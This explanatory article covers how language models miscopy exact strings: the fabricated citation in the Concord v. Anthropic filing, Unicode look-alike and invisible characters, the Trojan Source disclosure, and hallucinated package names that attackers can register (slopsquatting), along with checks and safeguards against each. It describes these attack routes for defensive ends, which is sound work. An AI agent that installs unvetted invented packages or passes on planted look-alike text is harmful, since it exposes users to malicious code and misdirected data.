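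These cases have caused well-documented harm, including fines, extra work for courts and opponents, and damage to lawyers' reputations, but how much of it comes from small errors is undocumented. Charlotin's categories don't record how far a false quotation was from the real one, so a single changed word and a wholly invented paragraph can fall into the same group. The database is also biased toward conspicuous errors, because a judge who can't find a cited case will ask where it came from, while one wrong digit looks like an ordinary typo and may never appear in a decision.

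Liu and colleagues built a benchmark that tests small changes more directly, by adding known errors to excerpts from real briefs. To make a false quotation, they replaced one or two words with words of similar meaning. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, detected 95.2 percent of these changes but only 52.8 percent of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. It found 84.4 percent of all planted errors, but its overall F1 score was 55.0 percent, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

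### The *Concord* citation

In 2025, a model changed a real article's title and authors in a court filing. Concord and other music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, had submitted a statement about how large a sample of Claude's conversations the company should hand over. Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, said one of its lawyers used a Google search to find an article that supported her statement.

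Dukanovic (2025), in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, explains what came next. Dukanovic, another lawyer at the firm, gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. The table compares the article with the citation that the firm filed, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025) reproduces:

| Part | Article | Citation as filed |
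|---|---|---|
| Authors | Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel |
| Title | *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (main title) | *A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data* |
| Journal and year | *The American Statistician*, 2024 | correct |
| Volume and pages | 78, 437–449 | correct, after the lawyers fixed them |
| Link | | correct |

The link contains the year and the journal's serial number, but not the title or the authors. Everything that Claude got right could therefore have come from the link. The declaration doesn't state whether Claude opened the page. If it didn't, it had to fill in the rest, and produced a title that would suit a statistics journal.

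Claude's formatting also introduced two smaller errors. It changed the title of one source from *Computing Necessary Sample Size* to *Sample Size Estimation*, and the company name Windward Environmental to Lower Windward Environmental. All of the errors involve more than one character. They resemble what happens when a model rewrites text it should have copied, and the result is fluent and about the right length.

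Dukanovic called the false citation an honest mistake, since the article exists and supports Chen's argument. The publishers replied in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that the sworn statement undeniably contained false information from Claude. Judge Susan van Keulen called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination" in her order of May 23, 2025, in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*. But she also accepted that a person had found the article and that the link was right, so the matter was serious but less grave than it had first seemed.

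The judge still struck the paragraph that relied on the article and wrote that the problem damaged the credibility of Chen's whole statement. She also asked how a manual check could have missed a completely different title. The lawyers had opened the link and read the article. They had corrected the volume and page numbers, the errors most like typing mistakes, but missed the wrong title, which was the largest error.

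## Look-alike characters, invisible characters and near-miss names

The lawyers in the *Concord* case could have noticed the wrong title by rereading the citation. But rereading doesn't help when two different strings look the same on screen, and it doesn't help much when a model writes a plausible package name that nobody on the project has seen before.

### One word stored in two ways

The two ways of storing é give two versions of the word "café":

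| | Single é | Plain e plus accent |
|---|---|---|
| Code points | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 |
| Length in Python | 4 | 5 |

Words that look identical to a reader can be different to a program that compares code points. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview* demonstrates this in Python, where two versions of é are unequal until the program converts them to the same form.

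A model's input depends on its tokenizer. Many tokenizers work directly on the bytes, so the two versions become different tokens, just as "red" and "Red" do. Other tokenizers first convert the text to one form, so the input no longer shows which version the user typed. When the model writes the word, it will probably use the single é, which is much more common. If a database stores "Café Luna" with a separate accent, an agent that searches for the name may find nothing and report that the customer doesn't exist.

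Other pairs cause similar trouble:

| Difference | Code points | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Latin a and Cyrillic а | U+0061, U+0430 | A program treats one name as two |
| Straight ' and curly ’ | U+0027, U+2019 | A search for "don't" misses "don’t", and Python rejects code with curly quotes around a string |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | The staff number 4719 with a hidden space matches no employee |
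| Right-to-left mark | U+200F | Text near the mark may appear in a different order |

These differences also arise by accident. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) describes a programmer who types the first letters of a name on an English keyboard, then switches to a Russian one. The O looks the same in both alphabets, so the programmer can't see the mistake. When the programmer later types the name correctly, the compiler reports that it doesn't exist. In another example, a short program should fill a whole table with zeros, but one loop counter is a Cyrillic і and the other is a Latin i, so the program fills only the diagonal and runs without an error.

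A model can run into the same problem when it edits a file. If the file contains a curly apostrophe and the model writes a straight one in its search text, an exact search-and-replace edit fails visibly. If the model rewrites the whole file, it may straighten every apostrophe without anyone noticing. There is little data on how often this happens. GPT-5 did well at restoring altered text in the test by Hou and colleagues, so it evidently recognizes many look-alikes. When copying text, a model with that skill may correct a character it should have left alone.

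Altered characters can also mislead automated filters. *Hackers are using 'invisible' Unicode characters to sneak phishing lures into emails* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports their use in phishing.

### What normalization repairs and damages

Normalization converts different encodings of the same text into one standard form. The form called NFC joins a letter and its accent into a single code point where Unicode has one. NFKC does this too, and also replaces stylistic variants, such as the full-width letters in some Japanese text, with ordinary characters:

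| Original | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e plus combining accent | é | é |
| Ａ (full-width) | Ａ | A |
| 10² | 10² | 102 |
| 2½ mg | 2½ mg | 21⁄2 mg |
| Curly ’ | ’ | ’ |
| Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а |
| Zero-width space | still there | still there |

NFC is safe for most text, but it erases a few real distinctions. For example, it replaces U+FA19, an older form of the Japanese character 神 that appears in some names, with the standard U+795E. It also changes the stored bytes, so a file name or checksum may no longer match. NFKC can do much more harm. It changes the dose of 2½ mg in the table to 21⁄2 mg, which reads as 21 halves, or 10.5 mg.

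The Unicode Consortium therefore recommends NFC for comparing names in case-sensitive programming languages and NFKC in case-insensitive ones. It advises against silently normalizing the text inside a program's quotation marks, which may be data. The same caution makes sense for documents and databases, where software can keep the original string and normalize only the copies it uses for comparison.

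### Look-alike tables

Neither form of normalization merges Latin a with Cyrillic а, because they are different letters. To detect such pairs, a program can use the look-alike table in Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). It computes a "skeleton" for each string in four main steps:

1. Separate accents from their letters.
2. Remove invisible characters such as zero-width spaces.
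3. Replace each character with a standard look-alike from the table.
4. Separate any accents that the replacements introduced.

Two strings with the same skeleton are easy to confuse. The word "paypal" with two Cyrillic а's has the same skeleton as the ordinary Latin version. A simpler check for mixed alphabets would also catch this one, but it would miss "ѕсоре", which is entirely Cyrillic. Strings that run from right to left need an extra step before their skeletons are compared.

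The table produces many false alarms because many ordinary Latin and Cyrillic words have a look-alike in the other alphabet. The Unicode Consortium suggests considering the context. For example, the Latin word "circle" is normal in a .com address and its Cyrillic look-alike is normal under the Russian ending .рф, but a browser might warn the user if either word appeared under the other ending.

A skeleton is also useless as a corrected version of the text. The table replaces the digit 1 with a lowercase L, so the staff number 4719 becomes 47l9. The table covers about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. They disagree partly because the table goes by appearance and NFKC by meaning. For example, the old long s, ſ, becomes f in the table and s in NFKC.

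Deleting every invisible character also damages legitimate text. A Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner means "names of" without it. The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to display correctly. The standard leaves both characters out of its recommended set for identifiers such as account names, where losing them does less harm than in a document.

### The Trojan Source disclosure

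In 2021, Boucher and Anderson showed that invisible characters could hide malicious code from a reviewer (*Trojan Source*, 2023). Unicode has control characters for mixing right-to-left scripts, such as Arabic and Hebrew, with left-to-right ones. Inside source code, these characters can change the order of the text on the screen but not the order in which the compiler reads it. A reviewer might see what looks like a working security check when it is really part of a comment and never runs.

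They began warning 19 companies and organizations on July 25, 2021, and gave them 99 days to prepare before publication. All 19 confirmed receipt and nine committed to a patch, though some dismissed the report at first because it didn't resemble a known type of flaw. These are some of the responses:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Shows a warning and makes the direction characters visible |
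| Bitbucket | Shows the direction characters as code points |
| GitLab, Visual Studio Code | Show direction characters and possible look-alike letters |
| Rust compiler | Reports an error |
| GCC compiler | Warns by default |
| LLVM compiler project | Added the check to a separate tool, to keep the compiler fast |
| Java | No change, because the team considered it a problem for code editors |

GitHub also searched more than a billion public commits (saved changes) from 2021 for direction characters without a matching end marker. The search found 7,444 commits, and 98.8 percent of the results were false positives. Many probably came from tools that insert direction characters carelessly. The rest included deliberately obscured JavaScript and some experiments with similar techniques, so the results are weak evidence of a widespread attack.

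The simplest defense is to ban direction characters from source code, but this penalizes people who write comments in Arabic or Hebrew. Boucher and Anderson prefer to ban only direction characters that lack an end marker. A working group set up by the Unicode Consortium (2023) produced the source code standard described above. In it, the group advises that editors display code according to its structure and recommends tools that remove unnecessary direction characters.

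A language model that reviews code receives the characters in their stored order, so the order shown on screen doesn't affect it as it does a human reviewer. But the model may fail to detect or flag these characters. A fixed check for them takes little computation and is much more dependable.

### Package names that models invent

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of other people's code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model makes up a package name, the installation normally fails with an error, but if an attacker has registered that name, the same command silently installs the attacker's code. This attack is called "slopsquatting". Nesbitt (2025), in *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion*, traces the term to a conversation with Seth Larson in April 2025.

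An earlier experiment showed that people do install such packages. Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending the nonexistent package `huggingface-cli` and registered a harmless one under that name. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Download counts usually include automated copying, so probably far fewer people installed it.

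*We Have a Package for You!*, a large study of invented package names by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, covered 576,000 code samples from 16 models of 2023 and 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7 percent. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. 43 percent of the invented names came back every time, so an attacker could predict many of them.

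Most of the names were not misspellings of real package names. Of 76,489 invented Python names, 13.4 percent were one or two edits from a real package, and 48.6 percent were at least six edits away. Another 8.7 percent were real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for Python.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November:

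| Model | Invented share of packages named | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The Claude models ran without extended thinking. GPT-5.4-mini used minimal reasoning and declined or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. None of the models could look names up, so an agent with access to the registry might do better. The open model, DeepSeek, was no longer an outlier, but no model did better than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 percent in the earlier study. At these rates, if errors were independent, a developer who asked 100 such questions would have a chance of roughly 90 percent or higher of getting at least one invented name.

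Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 were one edit from a real package name and 81 were within two. These shares are far higher than the 13.4 percent in the earlier study, but the figures aren't comparable because Churilov measured only the names that every model invented. An invented name can also be close to a real one by chance, since a six-character name has nearly 500 possible neighbors at one edit and roughly 100,000 at two, and the two registries hold about five million names. Churilov considers a distance of two edits too loose to be informative.

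Some near misses come from confusing the name used to install a package with the name used to import it. In Python, `import skimage` is correct, but the package to install is `scikit-image`, so an install command for `skimage` would be wrong. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted 26 such correct imports as names that all the models had invented.

Attackers have registered few of the invented names so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282, at least one of them with malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others as a precaution. A list of the shared names was accidentally public during this time. This had no detectable effect, but the study could have detected only a large one. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

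### Checking packages before installation

Three common defenses cover different parts of the problem:

| Defense | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry check: does the name exist? | Names nobody has registered | Names an attacker has registered |
| Lockfile: a record of exact versions, ideally with hashes of their contents | Unexpected changes to packages already in use | A malicious package that is already in the record |
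| Allowlist: only approved packages | Every unapproved name | A bad package that someone approved, or the wrong choice from the list |

Checking that a package exists in a registry doesn't show that it is safe. In *Package Hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues warn that a malicious package passes this check as soon as an attacker registers it, and that attackers can add convincing documentation. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 package recommendations as invented, but about half were for names that existed on PyPI. The classifier flagged these for suspicious descriptions, which doesn't prove that they were malicious, but the result shows how often a wrong name can lead to a real package.

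An allowlist is the strongest of the three if a person checks each new package before adding it. The reviewer should take the name from the project's official website, not from the model's answer, and check who published the package and when. An agent should not be able to add a package without this approval, because it can install one within seconds of inventing the name. Spracklen and colleagues also recommend an internal registry of vetted packages, though its safety depends on how well the packages are vetted.

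Public registries provide some protection. PyPI treats hyphens, underscores and dots in a name as the same character and blocks some names. On npm, only an organization's members can publish under its prefix, so outsiders could not register four of the 104 names. *TypoSmart* (2025) describes a deployed system that searches registries for deceptive near-copies of existing package names.

Developers can also reduce the number of invented names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), giving eight models relevant information from a package database lowered the share of invented Python packages from 24.7 to 11.5 percent. Some other methods raised the share, one of them to 32.3 percent. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model writes them, to try to eliminate invented ones. However, if the list of valid names comes straight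 from a public registry, it will also include any names an attacker has registered there.

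## Checking output for character errors

A registry lookup can confirm that a package exists, but not that it is the one the programmer needed. How much a check can find depends on what the output can be compared with. If the original text is available, a program can find every character that differs. If only a rule is available, such as the format of an account number, a program can find the strings that break it. If neither is available, someone has to reread the source or check a sample.

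### Comparing with the original

The most reliable check is a program that compares the output with the original, character by character. It takes moments and finds every copying error. It also flags a different encoding of é or an extra space at the end of a line.

If the model was asked to change part of a text, the output won't match the original as a whole, but a diff program can list the lines that differ. When someone asks for one new date in a 4,000-token document, the diff should show one changed line, and any other changed line needs an explanation. This works best with an edit format that leaves the other lines alone, because reformatting can hide one wrong digit among hundreds of harmless changes.

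For data that a model has moved to a new format, there are cheaper partial checks. Suppose the original lists three invoices: A-1041 for 250.00, A-1042 for 90.00 and A-1043 for 60.00. These are some possible errors in the copy and the checks that catch them:

| Error | Number of rows | Set of identifiers | Total amount | Whole rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1043 is missing | caught | caught | caught | caught |
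| A-1043 appears twice | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| A-1042 becomes A-1024 | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| 90.00 becomes 900.00 | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| A-1041 and A-1042 swap amounts | missed | missed | missed | caught |

The row count was right in the payroll example, but comparing the sets of staff numbers would have shown that Ana's was missing. If two correct amounts are swapped, only a comparison of whole rows will catch the error.

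Output that matches its source exactly can still be wrong, because the source may contain an error. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, models updating cancer guidelines copied the clinical trial number NCT0308190 from a published article. NCT numbers have eight digits after the letters, but this one has seven. Checking the number's length would catch this error, which an exact comparison with the article would miss.

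### Check digits and hashes

Rules for checking output include the grammar of a programming language, an official list of medical codes, and Anthropic's test for unexpected characters. Some identifiers also contain a check digit, which a program can calculate from the other digits.

Most payment card numbers use the Luhn check. Starting from the right, double every second digit, and subtract 9 from any result above 9. The number is valid if the sum is a multiple of 10. For 79927398713:

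| Digit | 7 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled? | | yes | | yes | | yes | | yes | | yes | |
| Value | 7 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The values add up to 70, so the number passes. If a model writes 3 instead of the 2, that digit contributes 6 instead of 4, so the sum becomes 72 and the number fails. Any single wrong digit makes the number fail, because no two digits have the same value after doubling.

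Swapping neighboring digits usually changes the sum too, because only one of the two is doubled. The exception is swapping 0 and 9, since doubling leaves both values the same (0 gives 0, and 9 gives 18 − 9 = 9). The numbers 4093 and 4903 therefore both add up to 20 and pass.

International bank account numbers (IBANs) use a stronger check with two digits. To check the fictitious British IBAN GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, a program moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. The result, 3214282912345698765432161182, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, as every valid IBAN does. Changing the last digit of the account number from 2 to 3 gives a remainder of 28.

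These checks target typing errors, but a single wrong token can change three digits at once. If the three new digits are random, the Luhn check misses about one such error in ten:

| Error | Luhn | Mod-97 (IBAN) |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | always caught | always caught |
| Two neighboring digits swapped | caught, except 09 and 90 | always caught |
| Two digits swapped across a third | never caught | always caught |
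| Three digits in a row replaced at random | about 1 in 10 missed | about 1 in 100 missed |

A cryptographic hash detects practically any change to a text. SHA-256, a common one, turns a text of any length into 256 bits, and the chance that a wrong copy has the same hash by accident is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Someone has to calculate the hash from the original and keep it, whereas a check digit is part of the number it checks. A hash shows only that something changed, not where, so it is useless for a document that the model had to edit. Software has to calculate the hash, because a model may make one up.

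### Valid but wrong values

A format check tests only whether a string follows a rule, and many strings follow the same rule. If a model copies another customer's account number, the number has the right length and correct check digits and belongs to a real account, so the check can't detect that the payment should go to someone else.

In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) describes such a case in an AI research assistant for a historical archive. The archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, and all but two of its 17,807 document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent cited a document number as a scan number, and the reference looked correct but led to the wrong item.

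One way to catch this error is to check a second piece of information, such as the name on the bank account or the title of the document. Another is to give the two kinds of number different prefixes, such as D and S, and have the software reject the wrong kind.

### Checking shell commands before they run

Althoubi tested how far rules can go with shell commands. The benchmark has 9,930 Bash commands for 482 programs. A fifth are valid examples written by people. The rest are altered versions with one of four faults: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, or an invalid option in its long or short form. A verifier checked each command in three ways without running it:

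| Check | Invalid commands caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Can Bash parse the command, and does the program exist? | 50.0% | 0% |
| The same, plus: do the program's help pages list the options? | 95.8% | 10.0% |

The syntax and program checks caught every error of their kind. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, which flagged real options that the software had failed to extract from the help pages. Skipping one ambiguous type of option reduced the false alarms to 7.0 percent and missed no further errors, but none of the planted errors were of that type. Althoubi suggests letting the syntax and program checks, which are exact, block a command and having the option check only warn the agent.

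False alarms would matter more in practice than in this test, where four commands in five were invalid. Suppose only one command in 100 is invalid. Out of 10,000 commands, the full verifier would catch about 96 of the 100 invalid ones and flag about 990 of the 9,900 valid ones, so roughly nine in ten warnings would be false. Nobody knows the real proportion of invalid commands, and Althoubi tested only 42 commands from an actual model, all of them valid.

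The verifier also can't determine what a command will do. A command that deletes the wrong folder can have correct syntax and name a real program with real options. To stop it, the software would have to compare the folder in the command with the one the user wanted to delete.

### A second reading or a sample

When the source is a paper form or a recording, a program has no source text to compare with the output. Clinical researchers have long dealt with this by entering the data twice and comparing the two versions. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies from 1978 to 2008 and found 29 errors per 10,000 fields after single entry and 14 after double entry. According to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, the method works even if the same person enters the data both times, because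 people rarely make the same mistake twice in the same place.

Two readings by the same model are not fully independent, since whatever made it misread a smudged 3 the first time is still there the second time. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o read invoices with two different prompts, one asking for the value of a particular field and the other for everything relevant in the document. The first tends to produce invented values for empty fields and the second to miss fields, so a disagreement between the two readings is a useful warning.

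Checking a sample takes less work than checking every entry, but it only detects common errors. If a random sample of 300 entries contains no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (with 95 percent confidence). Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take an error-free sample of about 30,000 entries. Sampling is better at finding large failures, such as a model losing its place halfway through a list, as long as the sample includes entries from every part of the list.

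### Token probabilities

A model's own uncertainty seems like a cheap way to find errors. If it gave the digit 3 a probability of only 55 percent, a person could check that digit. Kumar tested this on the invoices, where GPT-4o got about a quarter of the fields wrong. The score in this table is the chance that a correct field gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip:

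| Source of the confidence rating | Score |
|---|---|
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement between five attempts | 0.744 |
| Trained classifier with both readings, scan quality and other signals | 0.928 |

A token's probability measures how strongly the model favors it given the input. If a blurred scan makes an 8 look like a 3, the model can assign the 3 a very high probability. Even so, a classifier trained only on detailed statistics about the token probabilities in both readings scored 0.880, close to the 0.896 of one trained only on signals from the text-recognition software. Token probabilities are therefore more useful than their simple average suggests. The test had only 267 fields, and Kumar works for a company that processes financial documents.

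### Asking a model to check

Many users ask the model whether its answer is right. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they correct when the same text comes from someone else. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5 percent.

Reviewing output in a new conversation may help, but the benefit is uncertain. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them. The model found 28.3 percent of the errors in the original conversation and 27.1 percent in a new one. A second review in the original conversation found only 22.7 percent and raised more false alarms. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for new conversations over a single review in the original one, but this disappeared when Song excluded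 a run with unreliable records.

A different model may notice different errors. A follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), found that one review by Claude and one by another model together caught 56.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

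Combining many reviewers helps more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The same model run three times found nothing new. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but there may have been many, since GPT-5.5 without reasoning made 704 comments to find 66 of the errors.

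All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Models also have difficulty detecting omissions in medical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether a model would give the flawed note a lower score. Across eight versions of the test, the flawed note scored lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50 percent. Counting rows is a far more reliable way to find a missing record than asking a model.

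These studies planted mistakes of fact, logic or content, not single wrong characters, so their percentages don't apply directly to character errors. A model is probably no better at noticing one wrong digit in an account number, because the wrong number looks as plausible as the right one. Model judges are also poor at measuring damage to a document. When Laban and colleagues compared general-purpose measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, with their specialized scoring programs, the general measures captured at most 25 percent of the variation in scores.

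Giving the reviewer access to the source helps most. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial drafts with planted errors and could look up lines in the companies' statements. It caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. With nine lookups, the model is doing a comparison that a program could do with less computation, if the figures are machine-readable.

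### When the evidence is incomplete

Jeffries shows that a reviewer with incomplete evidence can miss an error. The archive's search tool returned at most 20 documents, so for 1920 it displayed "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive had 4,772. An agent that reported 20 documents in total was wrong, but its answer matched the tool's output.

Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on three faults in a tool's output: hidden limits on what the tool had searched, hidden limits on the number of results, and estimates presented as facts. Three models then judged whether the output supported each answer. They accepted the false answers in all 90 verdicts when given the original output, and rejected them in all 90 when the output stated the missing facts. The revised output sometimes also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the added facts may not explain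 the whole effect.

The verifiers' decisions also depended on which question they were asked. In a separate test, they judged 46 false answers that agents had actually given. When asked whether the tool's output supported the answer, they accepted 96 percent if they saw only that output and 61 percent if they were also given the missing facts. When they had the facts and were asked whether the answer was correct, they accepted none.

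Better wording did little to reduce confusion between document and scan numbers. In this test the output contained no scan number, and the improved version labeled the document number as such. Even so, 113 of 120 answers gave a false scan number, either the document number or an identifier from the archive link. For ten false answers of this type, the number of verdicts accepting them fell only from 18 of 30 to 14. A software rule is therefore much safer for identifiers than a label that a model has to interpret.

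### Human proofreading

People are better than models at noticing that a dose makes no sense for a small child, but they are not good at comparing long strings by eye. Garza and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which human inspectors made errors 16.4 to 30.0 percent of the time. Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015), in *Unreliable numbers*, estimate that people type about 3.5 percent of numbers incorrectly without noticing. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* says that entering the data twice is far better than checking by eye at reducing such errors.

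Proofreading is still worth doing when nothing better is available. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It adds that omissions may be especially hard for people to spot, a weakness that models share.

### How many errors remain

Even a good check can leave errors behind when there is enough data. Suppose a model copies 1,000,000 identifiers and gets one in 10,000 wrong, and a check misses one error in ten:

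1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 10 undetected errors

If a model makes about 100 errors and a check catches about 90, about ten remain. A second check that also misses one in ten leaves about one error if its misses are independent of the first check's, but leaves all ten if both checks miss the same errors. A Luhn check followed by a comparison with the customer's name is therefore better than two reviews by the same model, which are more likely to miss the same errors.

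False alarms make real errors harder to find. Suppose a model copies a list of about a million identifiers and gets 100 wrong. If a check catches 90 of those errors but also flags 1 percent of the correct identifiers, someone has to go through about 10,000 warnings to find the 90, and will probably stop reading them carefully. Comparing the copy exactly with the original would find all 100 errors without any false alarms, provided both lists use the same format.

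### A procedure without programming

Someone who can't program can do most of this with ordinary office software:

1. Save the original before giving it to the model, and never overwrite it.
2. For a document, open the original and the model's version in the word processor's compare function, and read every change it lists. In Microsoft Word, this is on the Review tab.
3. For a list, format two spreadsheet columns as text, then paste the original into column A and the copy into column B. The formatting has to come first, because Excel otherwise removes leading zeros and turns every digit after the fifteenth into a zero, which can hide an error.
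4. Check that both columns have the same number of rows. Then enter `=EXACT(A2,B2)` next to the first pair and copy the formula down. Every FALSE marks a difference. If the order may have changed, sort both columns first.
5. If the source is on paper or in an image, type the important numbers again without looking at the model's version, and compare the two with the same formula.
6. Before sending a payment or giving a medicine, confirm the value with a second fact, such as the name on the account or the strength on the label.

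## Letting software copy the exact text

Having ordinary software copy a string is often safer than having a model type it and checking for errors afterward, because software can copy a string of any length without a mistake. The model selects what goes in the text and where, and the software inserts the characters.

Suppose an agent has to write an incident report about a hospital's infusion pump. The report needs two exact strings from the hospital's records. One is the pump's identifier, a 36-character string of a common type called a UUID:

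`3f8a1c52-9b7e-4d06-a4c1-5e2f70b9d836`

The other is line 12 of the technician's log: "Set to 2.5 ml/h, delivered 25 ml/h."

A UUID has 32 hexadecimal digits and no check digit. Each digit has 15 wrong values, so there are 480 ways to get exactly one digit wrong, and every result looks like a UUID. Dropping the decimal point from the quotation would turn evidence of a fault into a record of a working pump.

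### Writing a program

The agent can write the report with markers where the two strings belong, then replace the markers with a short program:

```
report = draft.replace("[ID]", pump["id"])
report = report.replace("[QUOTE]", log[11])
```

Python counts from zero, so `log[11]` is line 12. The program would be no longer if the quotation ran to ten pages.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* recommended using programs to move data between tools. In its example, an agent downloads the transcript of a sales meeting and attaches it to a customer's record. If the agent calls the two tools directly, the model has to read the whole transcript and write it out again, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. Anthropic also warns that models may make more mistakes when they copy large documents between tools. A program can pass the transcript straight from one tool to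 the other. The article gives no error rates, but a program should avoid these copying mistakes because it transfers the exact text.

The program can be wrong. If the model writes `log[12]` to get line 12, the program will copy line 13 exactly, because counting starts at zero. The model may also type the identifier into the program instead of reading it from the record, which brings back the risk of copying errors. Passing the program inside a shell command can change its quotation marks, so it is safer to save the program in a file.

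### Labels in place of values

With a label, the model doesn't need to write code. It writes `[ID]`, and the harness looks up the label in a table and inserts the value. Anthropic describes a version designed for privacy. Software replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model receives the data, so the model can't miscopy the originals, and restores them when the agent passes the data to another tool.

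The model still has to write the right label. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, from September 2025, reports that Claude retrieved information more precisely when tools replaced UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with plain numbers starting at 0, but it gives no figures. Names have an advantage over numbers because a misspelled `cardiology_pump` probably matches nothing and causes an error. If the labels are the numbers 0 to 9, any wrong digit selects another pump.

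Labels can also stand for large pieces of data. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested this on a record of 25 scientific papers and the citations between them. In one version, the model received the record as text and had to write it all out again after a change. In the other, it could refer to the stored record by name and change a single entry. The second version passed 83 percent of the tests, compared with 33 percent for the first, but took 77 seconds instead of 31. The comparison used only six requests. The second version also let the model work in several steps, so avoiding the copying may not explain the whole gain.

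Most agent software still passes data as text at every step, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). But keeping text away from the model also has a drawback. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents on a chemistry simulator whose reports were up to 846,800 characters long. Some agents received the report in their input, shortened if necessary, while others received an outline of a file. Both groups computed the right value about equally often, but those with the outline gave it as their answer less often. A label therefore works better for the pump's identifier, which the model doesn't need to interpret, than for the technician's log, which it has to read.

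### Quotations that software inserts

For the quotation, the model can read the log and then point to the passage it wants. Matt Yeung of Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described such a method in 2024 in *Deterministic Quoting*. It works as follows:

1. Software splits the documents into passages, usually paragraphs, and gives each a unique label.
2. The model receives the relevant passages with their labels.
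3. It writes an answer and marks each quotation with a label.
4. The software discards whatever the model wrote as the quotation, looks up the label and inserts the original passage.
5. If the label doesn't exist, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

The reader sees the inserted passages in a blue box, separate from the model's own words. Yeung compared this method with an ordinary system, using GPT-4 on 60 private test cases. The text in the blue boxes contained no errors, as the design guarantees. But the passage was relevant only 92 percent of the time, versus 90 percent for the ordinary system, a difference of about one case. An exact quotation from the wrong part of the log would look as trustworthy as one from the right part.

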